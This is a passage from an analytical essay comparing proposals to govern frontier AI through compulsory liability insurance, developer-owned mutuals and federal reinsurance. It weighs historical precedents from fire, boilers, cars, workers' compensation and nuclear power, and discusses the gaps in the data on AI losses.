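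The premium would also understate the worst risks, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer would pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payout is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the danger would be worth $500 million a year to society but would lower the annual premium by only about $5 million.

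Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme losses, for example better protection against model theft and stronger containment of models during tests. This seems right for security but less convincing for safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, because an insurer might go many years without a claim that those safeguards would have prevented.

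### The liability rules behind Trout's plans

Trout's proposals for frontier developers go back to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a short workshop paper that predates AIUC's launch. The paper first addresses who should owe damages, then turns to insurance. Its proposed regime borrows much of its structure from American nuclear law and would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the type of threat or the people and infrastructure affected.

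For such events, Trout wants a frontier developer's liability to be strict, exclusive and limited. Even a careful developer would owe damages, though it could still argue that a victim was at fault for the accident or failed to limit the damage afterwards.

Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer. If a hospital used a frontier model and the model caused a catastrophe, the hospital and the company that adapted the model would owe nothing. Insurers could then commit more money to the developer's policy, because they wouldn't have to keep some back for claims against others involved in the same accident. The hospital would also have less reason to be careful, but Trout cites research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

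Trout would cap how much a developer could owe. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap would not necessarily encourage carelessness. Trout would set it well above what developers could otherwise afford and require them to buy insurance, so that victims could recover more than they can now. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how developers would respond.

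Compulsory insurance would deal with developers that can't pay for the harm they cause or that underestimate it, and it would keep the safest developers from leaving the insurance market. The losses would be too large for one insurer, so insurers would have to cover them jointly. Trout thinks this would also answer Abraham and Schwarcz's objection about competition between insurers, since insurers that share all the policies can't take customers from one another. To prevent the joint insurer from overcharging, Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

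Trout's later mandate and the proposed mutual both fit the idea of insurers as the main enforcers of AI safety. However, Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation, and leaves losses that private insurers cannot cover to government schemes.

### A narrow mandate and a broad one

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory. One is a broad, shallow and permissive mandate, which would apply to many developers and deployers and to many kinds of mostly small harm. It would require perhaps $100 million of cover, let insurers write exclusions and allow policies from almost any insurer.

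Insurers would probably sell these policies readily, but Trout expects them to do little to improve safety, because they would have many small customers and could wait for claims before adjusting prices. They would also exclude catastrophes from coverage wherever the law allowed.

The largest developers might use captive insurers, which they own, instead of buying cover from an outside insurer. A captive would formally meet an insurance requirement, but the developer would still pay for its own losses and get no independent check on its decisions. Smaller developers would have to buy whatever cover the market offered.

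Trout prefers a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a policy with a limit of at least about $2 billion, and the insurer could not exclude attacks with weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or large-scale breakdowns caused by AI agents. A captive, meaning an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not qualify if it belonged to a single developer. The insurer would also need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best, so that it could pay a claim and resist pressure to charge too little.

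Ordinary insurers would be unlikely to sell such a policy. Trout estimates, from conversations with people in the industry, that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost between $18 million and $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for typical cyber insurance with the same limit. Trout expects that insurers would not sell cover much above $500 million.

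Trout worries that no one would sell $2 billion of cover to any developer, however safe. A law that required this cover and did nothing else might therefore halt frontier development by accident. Weil is comfortable with a developer slowing down because its premium reflects the danger, but Trout calls stopping AI development for lack of available insurance "a pyrrhic victory". Trout's plan therefore includes two ways to create an insurer.

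The government would first encourage developers to set up a mutual. If they didn't, it would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers that together cover a risk the ordinary market has failed to cover. The association would probably charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents, but Trout still considers it an excellent second choice. Either body would probably be the only seller, and it would have too much at stake on each policy to wait for claims.

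The mutual or association would inspect developers and could require safeguards before covering them. A mutual might borrow engineers from its members for inspections and for setting these requirements. Trout also suggests requiring the insurer to search systematically for new threats, reasoning that insurers handle dangers much better when they have at least thought about them. A developer that failed to satisfy the only qualifying insurer could not meet the law's requirement.

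The proposed $2 billion limit seems low beside the rest of the plan. It is 1 per cent of the $200 billion liability cap in the 2024 paper. For the $10 billion developer in the earlier worked example, the $100 million precaution would cut the premium on a $2 billion policy by only $10 million a year. With a policy that small, the insurer would have to change the developer's conduct mainly through the policy's conditions, and the law would have to stop the developer from avoiding them. Trout treats $2 billion as a rough minimum, so lawmakers could choose a larger figure if someone would provide the cover.

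### A mutual owned by the developers

By early 2026, Trout was prioritising the mutual over the mandate. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout proposes that frontier developers form a non-profit insurer that they own together. Each developer would pay premiums based on its riskiness and level of activity, and the mutual would cover catastrophic losses that ordinary insurers avoid. The mandate and the joint insurer would be the fallback if the developers couldn't organise the mutual.

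*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) returned to the idea of a mutual insurer in September 2026. It argues that lawsuits are too slow and that most end in settlements written by lawyers, so nobody learns exactly what went wrong. A mutual would set standards for its members, pay for shared safety research and have members review one another's incidents.

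At about the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. A standards body can publish rules and criticise a company that breaks them. A mutual insurer can also charge that company a higher premium, and its other members have a financial reason to insist on this because they help pay if the company causes an accident.

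Suppose five developers each pay $200 million a year into a mutual that gives each of them $2 billion of cover. If one causes a $2 billion accident at the end of the first year, the mutual has collected only half of what it owes. The members would have to put in more money, unless the mutual had bought reinsurance. That gives the other four good reason to question the developer closely about its risks before an accident happens. But five companies can do little to spread a loss of that size. Trout concedes that pooling doesn't work very well for catastrophes and rests the case for the mutual mainly on prevention.

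The government's role could be small at first. Developers that agree on safety rules might fear antitrust prosecution, so Trout wants the government to signal that it won't challenge the mutual. The McCarran-Ferguson Act already exempts American insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but it doesn't permit boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily.

If the mutual refuses to cover a developer, that developer's competitors have helped make the decision, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary insurer. They may have refused because its safeguards are poor or because it is about to release a better product, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Incident reviews raise a milder version of the same problem, since a developer can't fully explain how its safeguards failed without revealing something about its systems to rivals. Trout replies that no single member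 would control the board, which should stop one company from using the mutual against another, but several established companies could still use it together against a newcomer.

A voluntary mutual also has little power over a developer that would rather not join. The developer most willing to cut corners would face the highest premium and the strictest conditions, and so gain the most by staying out. It might still join to reassure investors and customers, or because it expected the government to impose something worse. If neither reason was strong enough, the mutual would supervise only the more careful developers.

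### Stetler's three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes dividing AI losses among three institutions. The law would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance from private insurers. The industry would run a shared pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses. The federal government would reinsure extreme but very unlikely losses. The paper draws on American arrangements for nuclear accidents, terrorism, floods, crop failures and medical malpractice.

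Stetler and Trout both want the industry to share some of its losses. Stetler's pool would cover the frequent, smaller losses and pass the extreme ones to the government. Trout would create a shared insurer for catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary market. Trout's plan gives the industry more reason to think about disasters, because the industry would pay for the first few billion dollars of one. Stetler's would be easier for the industry to afford, since frequent small losses are more predictable.

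Stetler's plan would make safety rules part of the eligibility criteria for federal reinsurance, which could change with the technology. For example, the government might refuse to reinsure policies for developers that had not tested their models for dangerous capabilities. A private insurer that wanted federal protection would then have to check that a developer had done the tests, and a developer that had not would struggle to find the insurance the law required. Stetler presents this as an alternative to licensing schemes that depend on predicting which models will be dangerous. But someone would still have to decide which tests made a developer eligible, and if a government agency did so, its work would be much like licensing.

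### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Must developers buy cover? | Harms covered | Who insures them | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's standards, audits and insurance | No, but customers may insist | Failures of AI agents, such as false statements and data leaks | Established insurers, using AIUC-1 audits | Requires disclosure of severe incidents and clarifies the law |
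| Weil's mandatory insurance | Yes | Harms to others that private insurers can afford to pay for | Competing private insurers | Sets minimum cover, supervises insurers and oversees extreme risks |
| Trout's narrow mandate | Yes, at the frontier | Specific catastrophic risks | A mutual or a joint underwriting association | Defines the risks, requires cover and makes sure somebody sells it |
| The mutual of Trout, Kvist and Dattani | Not at first | Catastrophic risks | A non-profit insurer that developers own | Permits cooperation and can threaten a mandate |
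| Stetler's three tiers | Yes | Recurring losses through to extreme ones | Private insurers and an industry pool, with federal reinsurance | Requires cover, sets eligibility criteria and reinsures the extremes |

Some of these proposals could operate together. AIUC's staff support both voluntary insurance for the businesses that sell agents and a mutual for the developers whose models those agents use. Trout and colleagues suggest a separate mutual for frontier developers because they don't expect the ordinary insurance market to cover the largest risks.

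Weil and Trout disagree more sharply about competition. Weil relies on it to make insurers price risk accurately, since an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. That works well for harms frequent enough for mistakes to show up in the accounts. But if a disaster might happen once in a century, an insurer could charge half the right premium for decades and look more successful than its careful rivals. Trout expects competing insurers to do roughly this in a new market, and partly for that reason prefers a single insurer with a high financial rating.

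Competition among insurers also determines how serious a refusal of cover is. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that one insurer turns away can try another. This protects developers from an underwriter's misjudgment, but it also lets a reckless developer look for the least demanding insurer. Under Trout's mandate there would probably be no other insurer to try, so a refusal would have much the same effect as a regulator withdrawing a licence. A developer that loses a licence can usually challenge the decision in court, and a law that gave one private insurer the same power would need to provide some way to appeal its refusals.

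## Did insurers make earlier technologies safer without public rules?

People who want insurers to govern AI often appeal to history. In the article that proposed a mutual for AI developers, Trout credits insurers with helping make fire, electricity, cars, factories and nuclear power safer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurance has been the "load-bearing regulator" of risky American industries for more than a century.

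Insurers did real safety work in all these cases. It is harder to show that this work reduced accidents, since governments were usually passing laws at the same time and the technology was improving anyway.

### Fire and electricity

Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, and fires there became much more costly. Trout says the city's fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. They had more reason to do so than a single homeowner, because a brick house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all of them.

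The factory mutuals of New England are probably the best example of insurers improving safety with little help from the state. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, started the first one in 1835 after his insurer refused to lower his premium for a mill he had made more fire-resistant. The mutuals inspected mills and later pressed members to install sprinklers, and premiums fell sharply as fires did less damage. No law made mill owners join, but they already had strong reasons to prevent fires, which would stop production and send customers elsewhere.

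Electric lighting brought a new fire hazard in the late nineteenth century. The engineer William Merrill inspected wiring for insurers at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and the next year insurers paid for the small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers submitted wires, fuses and switches, and the laboratory listed the ones that passed. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write model safety codes. According to CSIS, these codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set their prices accordingly.

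Insurers worked out standards for safe wiring, probably sooner than legislators would have, and governments then required them. Until then, a builder willing to go without insurance could ignore the code. Public water supplies, professional fire brigades and better equipment also reduced losses over the same period, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Steam boilers

Steam boilers allow a rough comparison between public and private inspection. In the United States, federal inspectors examined the boilers on passenger steamboats, while insurers examined many of those in factories. In 1852, after decades of explosions, Congress gave the steamboat inspectors real powers to test boilers and license engineers. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years. Even so, in 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people.

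A year later the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut. It spent much of its premium income on inspectors who looked for corrosion and faulty valves, because finding a weak boiler was cheaper than paying for an explosion. Factory owners bought this insurance voluntarily, and the arrangement is close to what Ben-Shahar and Logue have in mind.

Many owners did not buy boiler insurance, however, and factory boilers kept exploding. One explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. The state passed boiler rules two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code, which most states eventually made compulsory.

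Insurance companies' inspectors still carry out many of the boiler inspections that state law requires. This resembles Weil's plan to have insurers check AI developers, except that for boilers the engineers' code, not the insurer, defines what is safe. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but boilers were also getting stronger. Careful owners were probably the most likely to buy insurance, so a good record among insured boilers would not show how much the inspections achieved.

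### Cars

Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and CSIS reports that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. In 1959 car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design. Trout says that insurers' ratings and their lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90 per cent drop in road deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century.

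Most of that drop came too early for the Institute to have caused it. American road deaths fell by about 70 per cent between 1925 and 1960, when the Institute was a year old, from about 18 per 100 million miles to about 5. They then fell to 1.7 in 1997. The federal road-safety agency began publishing crash-test results for new cars in 1979, and the Institute did not start its well-known frontal crash ratings until 1995, although Trout also writes that insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the agency did.

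Insurers made a difference on airbags by changing the law. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm and other insurers sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not justified its decision. Congress later required airbags in all new cars, whereas a discount on premiums would have reached only the drivers who wanted the discount.

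The moral hazard that Cohen and Dehejia found led to more traffic deaths, so making insurance compulsory may even have made the roads less safe. Other researchers have compared states where injured people must sue the driver at fault with "no-fault" states, where their own insurer pays. According to Trout, they found no conclusive evidence that no-fault states have more accidents. Changing which insurer pays seems to have made little difference to how people drive.

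### Workers' compensation

Trout's example from industry looks more impressive, because injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In the 1910s, most states passed workers' compensation laws, which make employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were careless. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and Trout credits the fall in injuries to the better technology and safer practices that followed.

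By then insurers had been covering employers for a generation. The first American liability policies, sold in the 1880s, protected employers against lawsuits from their workers, according to Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (2005). Courts soon recognised that an insurer could encourage safety by charging dangerous businesses more. But the reformers of the early 1900s were mainly worried that injured workers were getting too little money, and Abraham finds that they paid little attention to prevention. If insurers' engineers caused the later fall in injuries, they seem to have needed the new laws first. Trout draws a similar lesson and uses the example to argue for clearer liability.

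The halving itself is weak evidence about insurers. The period begins several years after most of the laws passed and includes the Depression and a world war, which changed who was working and what they made. State factory inspectors, trade unions and new machinery also affected safety.

Studies that compare places and industries are more informative, but they disagree. The economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states adopted workers' compensation. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used much later data and estimated that American workplaces would have substantially more deaths without workers' compensation. Neither result separates the effect of insurers from the effect of the law, because an employer owes the compensation whether it buys insurance or pays claims itself. Harrington and Danzon's work on capped premiums is better evidence that insurers themselves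 can prevent some injuries.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Trout relies on nuclear power more than on any other precedent. In the 1950s private insurers would sell only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and utilities were reluctant to build without more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government agreed to cover another $500 million, and the owner could not be sued for more than the combined $560 million. The Act was based on the assumption that private insurers were too cautious, according to *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood 1981). Wood was an economist who had worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

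Congress later replaced the government's $500 million with money from the industry. After the latest adjustments, in 2023 and 2024, the system looks like this.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second layer | The owners of all the country's large reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
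| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident uses up the first. If an accident did $3 billion of damage, American Nuclear Insurers would pay $500 million, and the owners of some 95 reactors would share the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. The law caps the charge at about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the money would take a little more than a year.

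Private insurers therefore provide only about 3 per cent of the money available after an accident. Trout acknowledges that their maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation. It has probably shrunk, since $60 million in 1957 would be worth more than $650 million today.

The second layer gives owners a reason to worry about one another's plants, but it does not reward a careful owner directly, because everyone owes the same amount per reactor. Reitze and Rowe (1987) objected that deferring the premiums created only an illusion of cover, and that the Act was badly underfunded for a serious accident. They wanted the utilities to build up their own compensation fund if insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress raised the premiums sharply in 1988, but the owners still don't pay them in advance.

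### Who watches the reactors

American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on the liability insurance in the first layer. Its engineers inspect each site, and a poor result can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with the industry's private safety index. This is good evidence that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but it is unclear how much they add, since they often reach the same conclusion as inspectors who were already there.

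The surcharge was probably never a strong incentive by itself. In 1981 the average liability premium was about $380,000 a year per reactor, and it seems to have varied mainly with the size of the plant and the number of people living nearby. A utility would lose far more from having to shut a reactor for a month.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual, covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacing their electricity during a long shutdown. These losses can be much larger than what a utility owes to the public. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the claims for damages were settled for $25 million, while repairs and clean-up used up all $300 million of the plant's property insurance. NEIL is thus an imperfect model for the AI mutual that Trout proposes, which would mainly cover harm to other people.

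NEIL makes its members join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO, which is not an insurer, inspects plants, shares good practice and puts pressure on utilities that fall behind. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the NRC.

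That utility was Philadelphia Electric. The NRC had already ordered its Peach Bottom plant to shut down in 1987, after finding that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's private warnings had not changed how the managers ran the plant, and they had much more influence once a public agency had closed it.

### Who made reactors safer?

Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, "in no small part thanks to insurers". In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992), James Taylor, who ran the NRC's staff, attributed the early part of that fall largely to the rules that the NRC imposed after Three Mile Island. He also reported that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core had dropped substantially since the 1970s.

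One of those rules required plants to improve a backup system that supplies cooling water, and the system became between 5 and 100 times more reliable. Others required better control rooms and emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew what had gone wrong. The NRC also began testing operators in simulators. The report also credits the industry, in part because INPO studied why reactors shut down unexpectedly and recommended ways to prevent it. By 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 automatic shutdowns a year, close to the industry's target of 1.5. The report does not list insurers among the causes of these improvements.

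A regulator has an interest in praising its own rules, and Taylor concedes that the separate contributions of the NRC, INPO and the utilities "cannot be measured". But the timing also counts against giving insurers most of the credit. They had covered reactors since 1957, and the large improvement came after 1979, when the NRC tightened its rules and INPO began its inspections. NEIL probably helped by making INPO membership a condition of cover, but every plant already needed a federal licence and had federal inspectors on site.

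Trout's own 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent names the constant threat of government action as one of the things that made INPO effective.

### One in 400 or one in 20,000?

Trout also argues that insurers understood the danger of nuclear power better than the government did. According to Trout, insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. The Reactor Safety Study, which the government published in 1975, put it at 1 in 20,000. With the 70 or so reactors then running, the insurers' estimate implied an accident roughly every six years, and the government's implied one in almost 300 years.

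Trout takes the 1 in 400 figure from a 1981 study that inferred it from the insurers' premiums. Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, had used a similar method in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Wood explains how the method worked. For the highest layers of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million. About $420 of that went on expenses, which left $580 for claims. If the insurers expected to break even, they must have put the chance of paying out the $1 million at 580 in a million, or about 1 in 1,700.

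The 1981 study used premiums from after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then America's standard commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years and had one accident of this kind, so anyone could have reached a figure close to the study's 1 in 400 by counting. That figure was also the middle of a range from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 750. The study is therefore poor evidence for Trout's claim that insurers' pricing was already remarkably accurate in the 1970s.

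Wood's paper provides a fairer test, because it uses the premiums that Denenberg had analysed six years before the accident. Those premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year of a loss as large as the $25 million in public claims, while the government study's figures implied 1 in 33,000. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers appear to have underestimated the danger by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66. A single accident cannot show which estimate was right, but this one fits the insurers' estimate better. The chance of seeing such an accident so soon was about 38 per cent on the insurers' figure and only 1.5 per cent on the government's.

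Trout is therefore probably right that the insurers' prices were a better guide, but the comparison between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 exaggerates how much better. The government's number is for a reactor core melting, while the insurers' is for any accident that causes a very large claim, which could happen without a meltdown.

The premiums may have reflected a minimum price rather than insurers' estimates of the danger. Wood reports that, according to the manager of the nuclear insurance pools, no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Denenberg calculated a chance of 1 in 1,700 from that same price, but an insurer that believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would also have charged it.

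Trout says that the NRC's 1992 analysis confirmed that the insurers were more accurate. But the analysis was mainly about whether the risk was falling, and Taylor warned that its estimates of the absolute level of risk were very uncertain. Even an accurate premium does not make a reactor safer, and Three Mile Island was insured when its core melted.

### Alone or beside the state

Insurers came closest to succeeding without public rules with Philadelphia's houses, New England's mills and the first insured factory boilers. In all three cases, they were largely protecting their own customers' property, and the customers wanted to avoid the loss anyway.

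Safety depended more on public rules when most of the victims were people other than the policyholder. Workers' compensation insurers acted after the law had made employers clearly liable. Car insurers got airbags into every new car through the courts and Congress. Nuclear insurers operated under compulsory cover, a special liability law and a federal regulator. Catastrophic AI accidents would also mostly harm people other than the policyholder, so these cases are the closer precedents for frontier developers.

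These earlier cases don't show that insurers were useless, and one modern study gives good evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm to others. Judson Boomhower, whose work Trout cites, examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental costs they could otherwise escape by going bankrupt. After the rule took effect, small producers did less environmental damage and also produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

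Some of the improvement therefore came from pushing risky companies out of the business rather than from insurers teaching them to be careful. A similar rule for AI might work the same way, by making the least careful developers too expensive to insure. Texas had to pass the rule first, and it kept its own drilling regulations and inspectors afterwards.

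## Who can judge AI risk better, insurers or public agencies?

An insurer setting a premium and an agency writing a safety rule both need to tell a dangerous AI system from a safe one. Ben-Shahar and Logue thought insurers were often better placed than governments to make that kind of judgment. The American government also once hoped that cyber insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and would then give discounts to companies that adopted them. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow.

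Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew, but insurers did little to make their customers' computers more secure. Schwarcz studies insurance law and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy. Their account of cyber insurance is the main evidence used by sceptics of AI insurance.

### What cyber insurers could not see

Cyber insurers started with very little data. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies notify people whose personal information was stolen. Those people could then sue, and insurers began selling cover for the lawsuits. But few laws required companies to report ransomware, spying or attacks that knocked their systems offline, and most companies kept quiet to protect their reputations. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most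 early policies therefore covered only data breaches, the only incidents on which insurers had some data. Even good records went out of date, because attackers changed their methods as defences improved.

Insurers also struggled to judge how well a particular company protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether the company used multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had left this off for a few old accounts, and an attacker needs only one such account. Technical testing would have caught the mistake, but brokers and clients wanted a quick application, and an insurer that insisted on testing could lose the customer to a rival.

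So most insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and sector. Two hospitals of the same size would pay about the same, even if only one had secured its old accounts. As with the flat premium in the earlier worked example, the careful hospital would get no discount for its precautions.

Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards to demand. When an attack succeeded, their claims files didn't always record which safeguards the company had in place, partly because the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want this written down. Without that information, insurers couldn't improve their questionnaires much from one year to the next.

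### Have cyber insurers improved?

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to solve these problems. Many now scan their policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and some work with cloud providers that already hold much of the information they need. They have also agreed on a few controls that every policyholder should have, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Trout concludes that insurers can find safeguards that stay useful as the technology changes.

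A CSIS report published in September 2026, eight months after Trout's essay, is less favourable. It finds that cyber underwriters never acquired tools to inspect their customers' internal security, never pooled incident data systematically and never settled on standards that an auditor could check. The two accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to. An outside scan can find a server that a company forgot to update, but it will usually miss an unprotected account on the internal network. A cloud provider may be able to see that account if it hosts the company's systems and the company agrees to share the information.

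Even if the scans work as Trout describes, the change in method doesn't show that policyholders suffer fewer attacks. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that revenue and sector predict losses fairly well across a large group of customers. But an insurer can become more profitable without making its customers any safer. If an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $90 million in claims doubles its prices, and the same attacks happen the next year, it collects $200 million and still pays $90 million.

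Comparing scanned companies with similar unscanned ones would give better evidence. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that companies willing to accept scanning were already more careful. Jin and Vasserman's study is closer to this kind of evidence, but it covers monitored drivers rather than companies.

The CSIS report itself says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. This is compatible with its criticism of them, because companies may well have bought whatever their insurers asked for without preventing many attacks.

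Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They predict that worries about whether AI liability can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham is also a leading skeptic of the claim that insurers make their customers safer. The two views are compatible because an insurer can build a large business on premiums that are accurate only on average.

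### What the public record of AI losses contains

AI insurers have the same shortage of data. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined the evidence available in 2026 from insurers' filings with state regulators, state AI laws, and public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Hinton (2026) gives their main figures in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of the 713 public incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, 599 (84 per cent) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits over generative AI in a separate database, 150 (60 per cent) alleged that a developer had infringed intellectual property or trained its models improperly.

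That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for every other kind of harm from generative AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that businesses that deploy AI barely appear in the data. An underwriter who wanted to know how often hiring software leads to a discrimination claim would find almost nothing useful in either database.

A larger database would not necessarily help, because a count of incidents doesn't give the failure rate. Twenty failures would be alarming among a hundred hiring products but might be a good record among a hundred thousand. To set a premium, an underwriter needs to know how many systems were in use, how many failed and what each failure cost.

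The incidents in these databases are also an unrepresentative sample. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes three of the main collections, all of which draw on news reports and so miss problems that companies find and fix in private. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. Part of the recent rise in recorded incidents comes from greater media interest in AI. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) warn against treating the size of its categories as a measure of how often each harm occurs.

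Lawsuits are easier to count, but the counts disagree. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Copyright made up 11.2 per cent of those cases and patents 11.9 per cent. Together they fall far short of the 60 per cent in the RAND figures. The two collections must define or gather their cases very differently, and an insurer would price copyright cover differently depending on which one it used.

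Lawsuits also take years, and many end in private settlements, as Trout and colleagues point out. Insurers pay for a lot of those settlements, so they should know things the public doesn't. But the German insurer Allianz says that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims involving AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in the claims data. Many of the losses appear under cyber, product liability or directors' liability instead. If an employee used a public chatbot without permission, the insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

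### Harm and liability are different risks

Even with better records, insurers and agencies would still look for different things. A liability insurer needs to predict what it will have to pay, whereas a public agency should care about harm whether or not anyone can sue over it.

*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares American federal court opinions about AI with recorded AI incidents. About 29 per cent of the opinions concern intellectual property, but the nearest incident category contains only two incidents, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Discrimination and unequal performance make up about 15 per cent of incidents, while the corresponding category makes up under 5 per cent of opinions. Another quarter of the incidents involve failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions.

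These percentages don't measure how likely a particular victim is to sue, because court opinions cover only some lawsuits and incident records only some harms. But they suggest that an insurer could become very good at predicting its own claims and still be a poor judge of which systems hurt people. It would study copyright closely because copyright claims are expensive, but it might give much less attention to an unfair hiring system whose victims never learn why they were rejected.

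Insurers also have to predict how courts will rule. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarizes a RAND panel discussion in which participants said that judges often lack the technical expertise to evaluate complex AI systems and may rule inconsistently. An underwriter could therefore misjudge a claim even after correctly predicting how the software would behave.

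### Testing a system before it causes a loss

Trout thinks the complaint about missing data is overstated, because every new technology starts without a record of losses. AI is also easier to test than nuclear power. An insurer can cheaply red-team an AI system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, whereas nobody could run hundreds of reactors to failure to estimate the risk of a meltdown.

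Suppose an insurer gives the screening company's software 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age. In 200 pairs, the software accepts the younger applicant and rejects the older one, and never does the reverse. If employers use it to screen 50,000 older applicants a year, it will probably reject about 1,000 of them because of their age. The insurer has learned this before anyone has sued, but it still has to guess how many of the 1,000 would find out, how many would sue and what a court would award.

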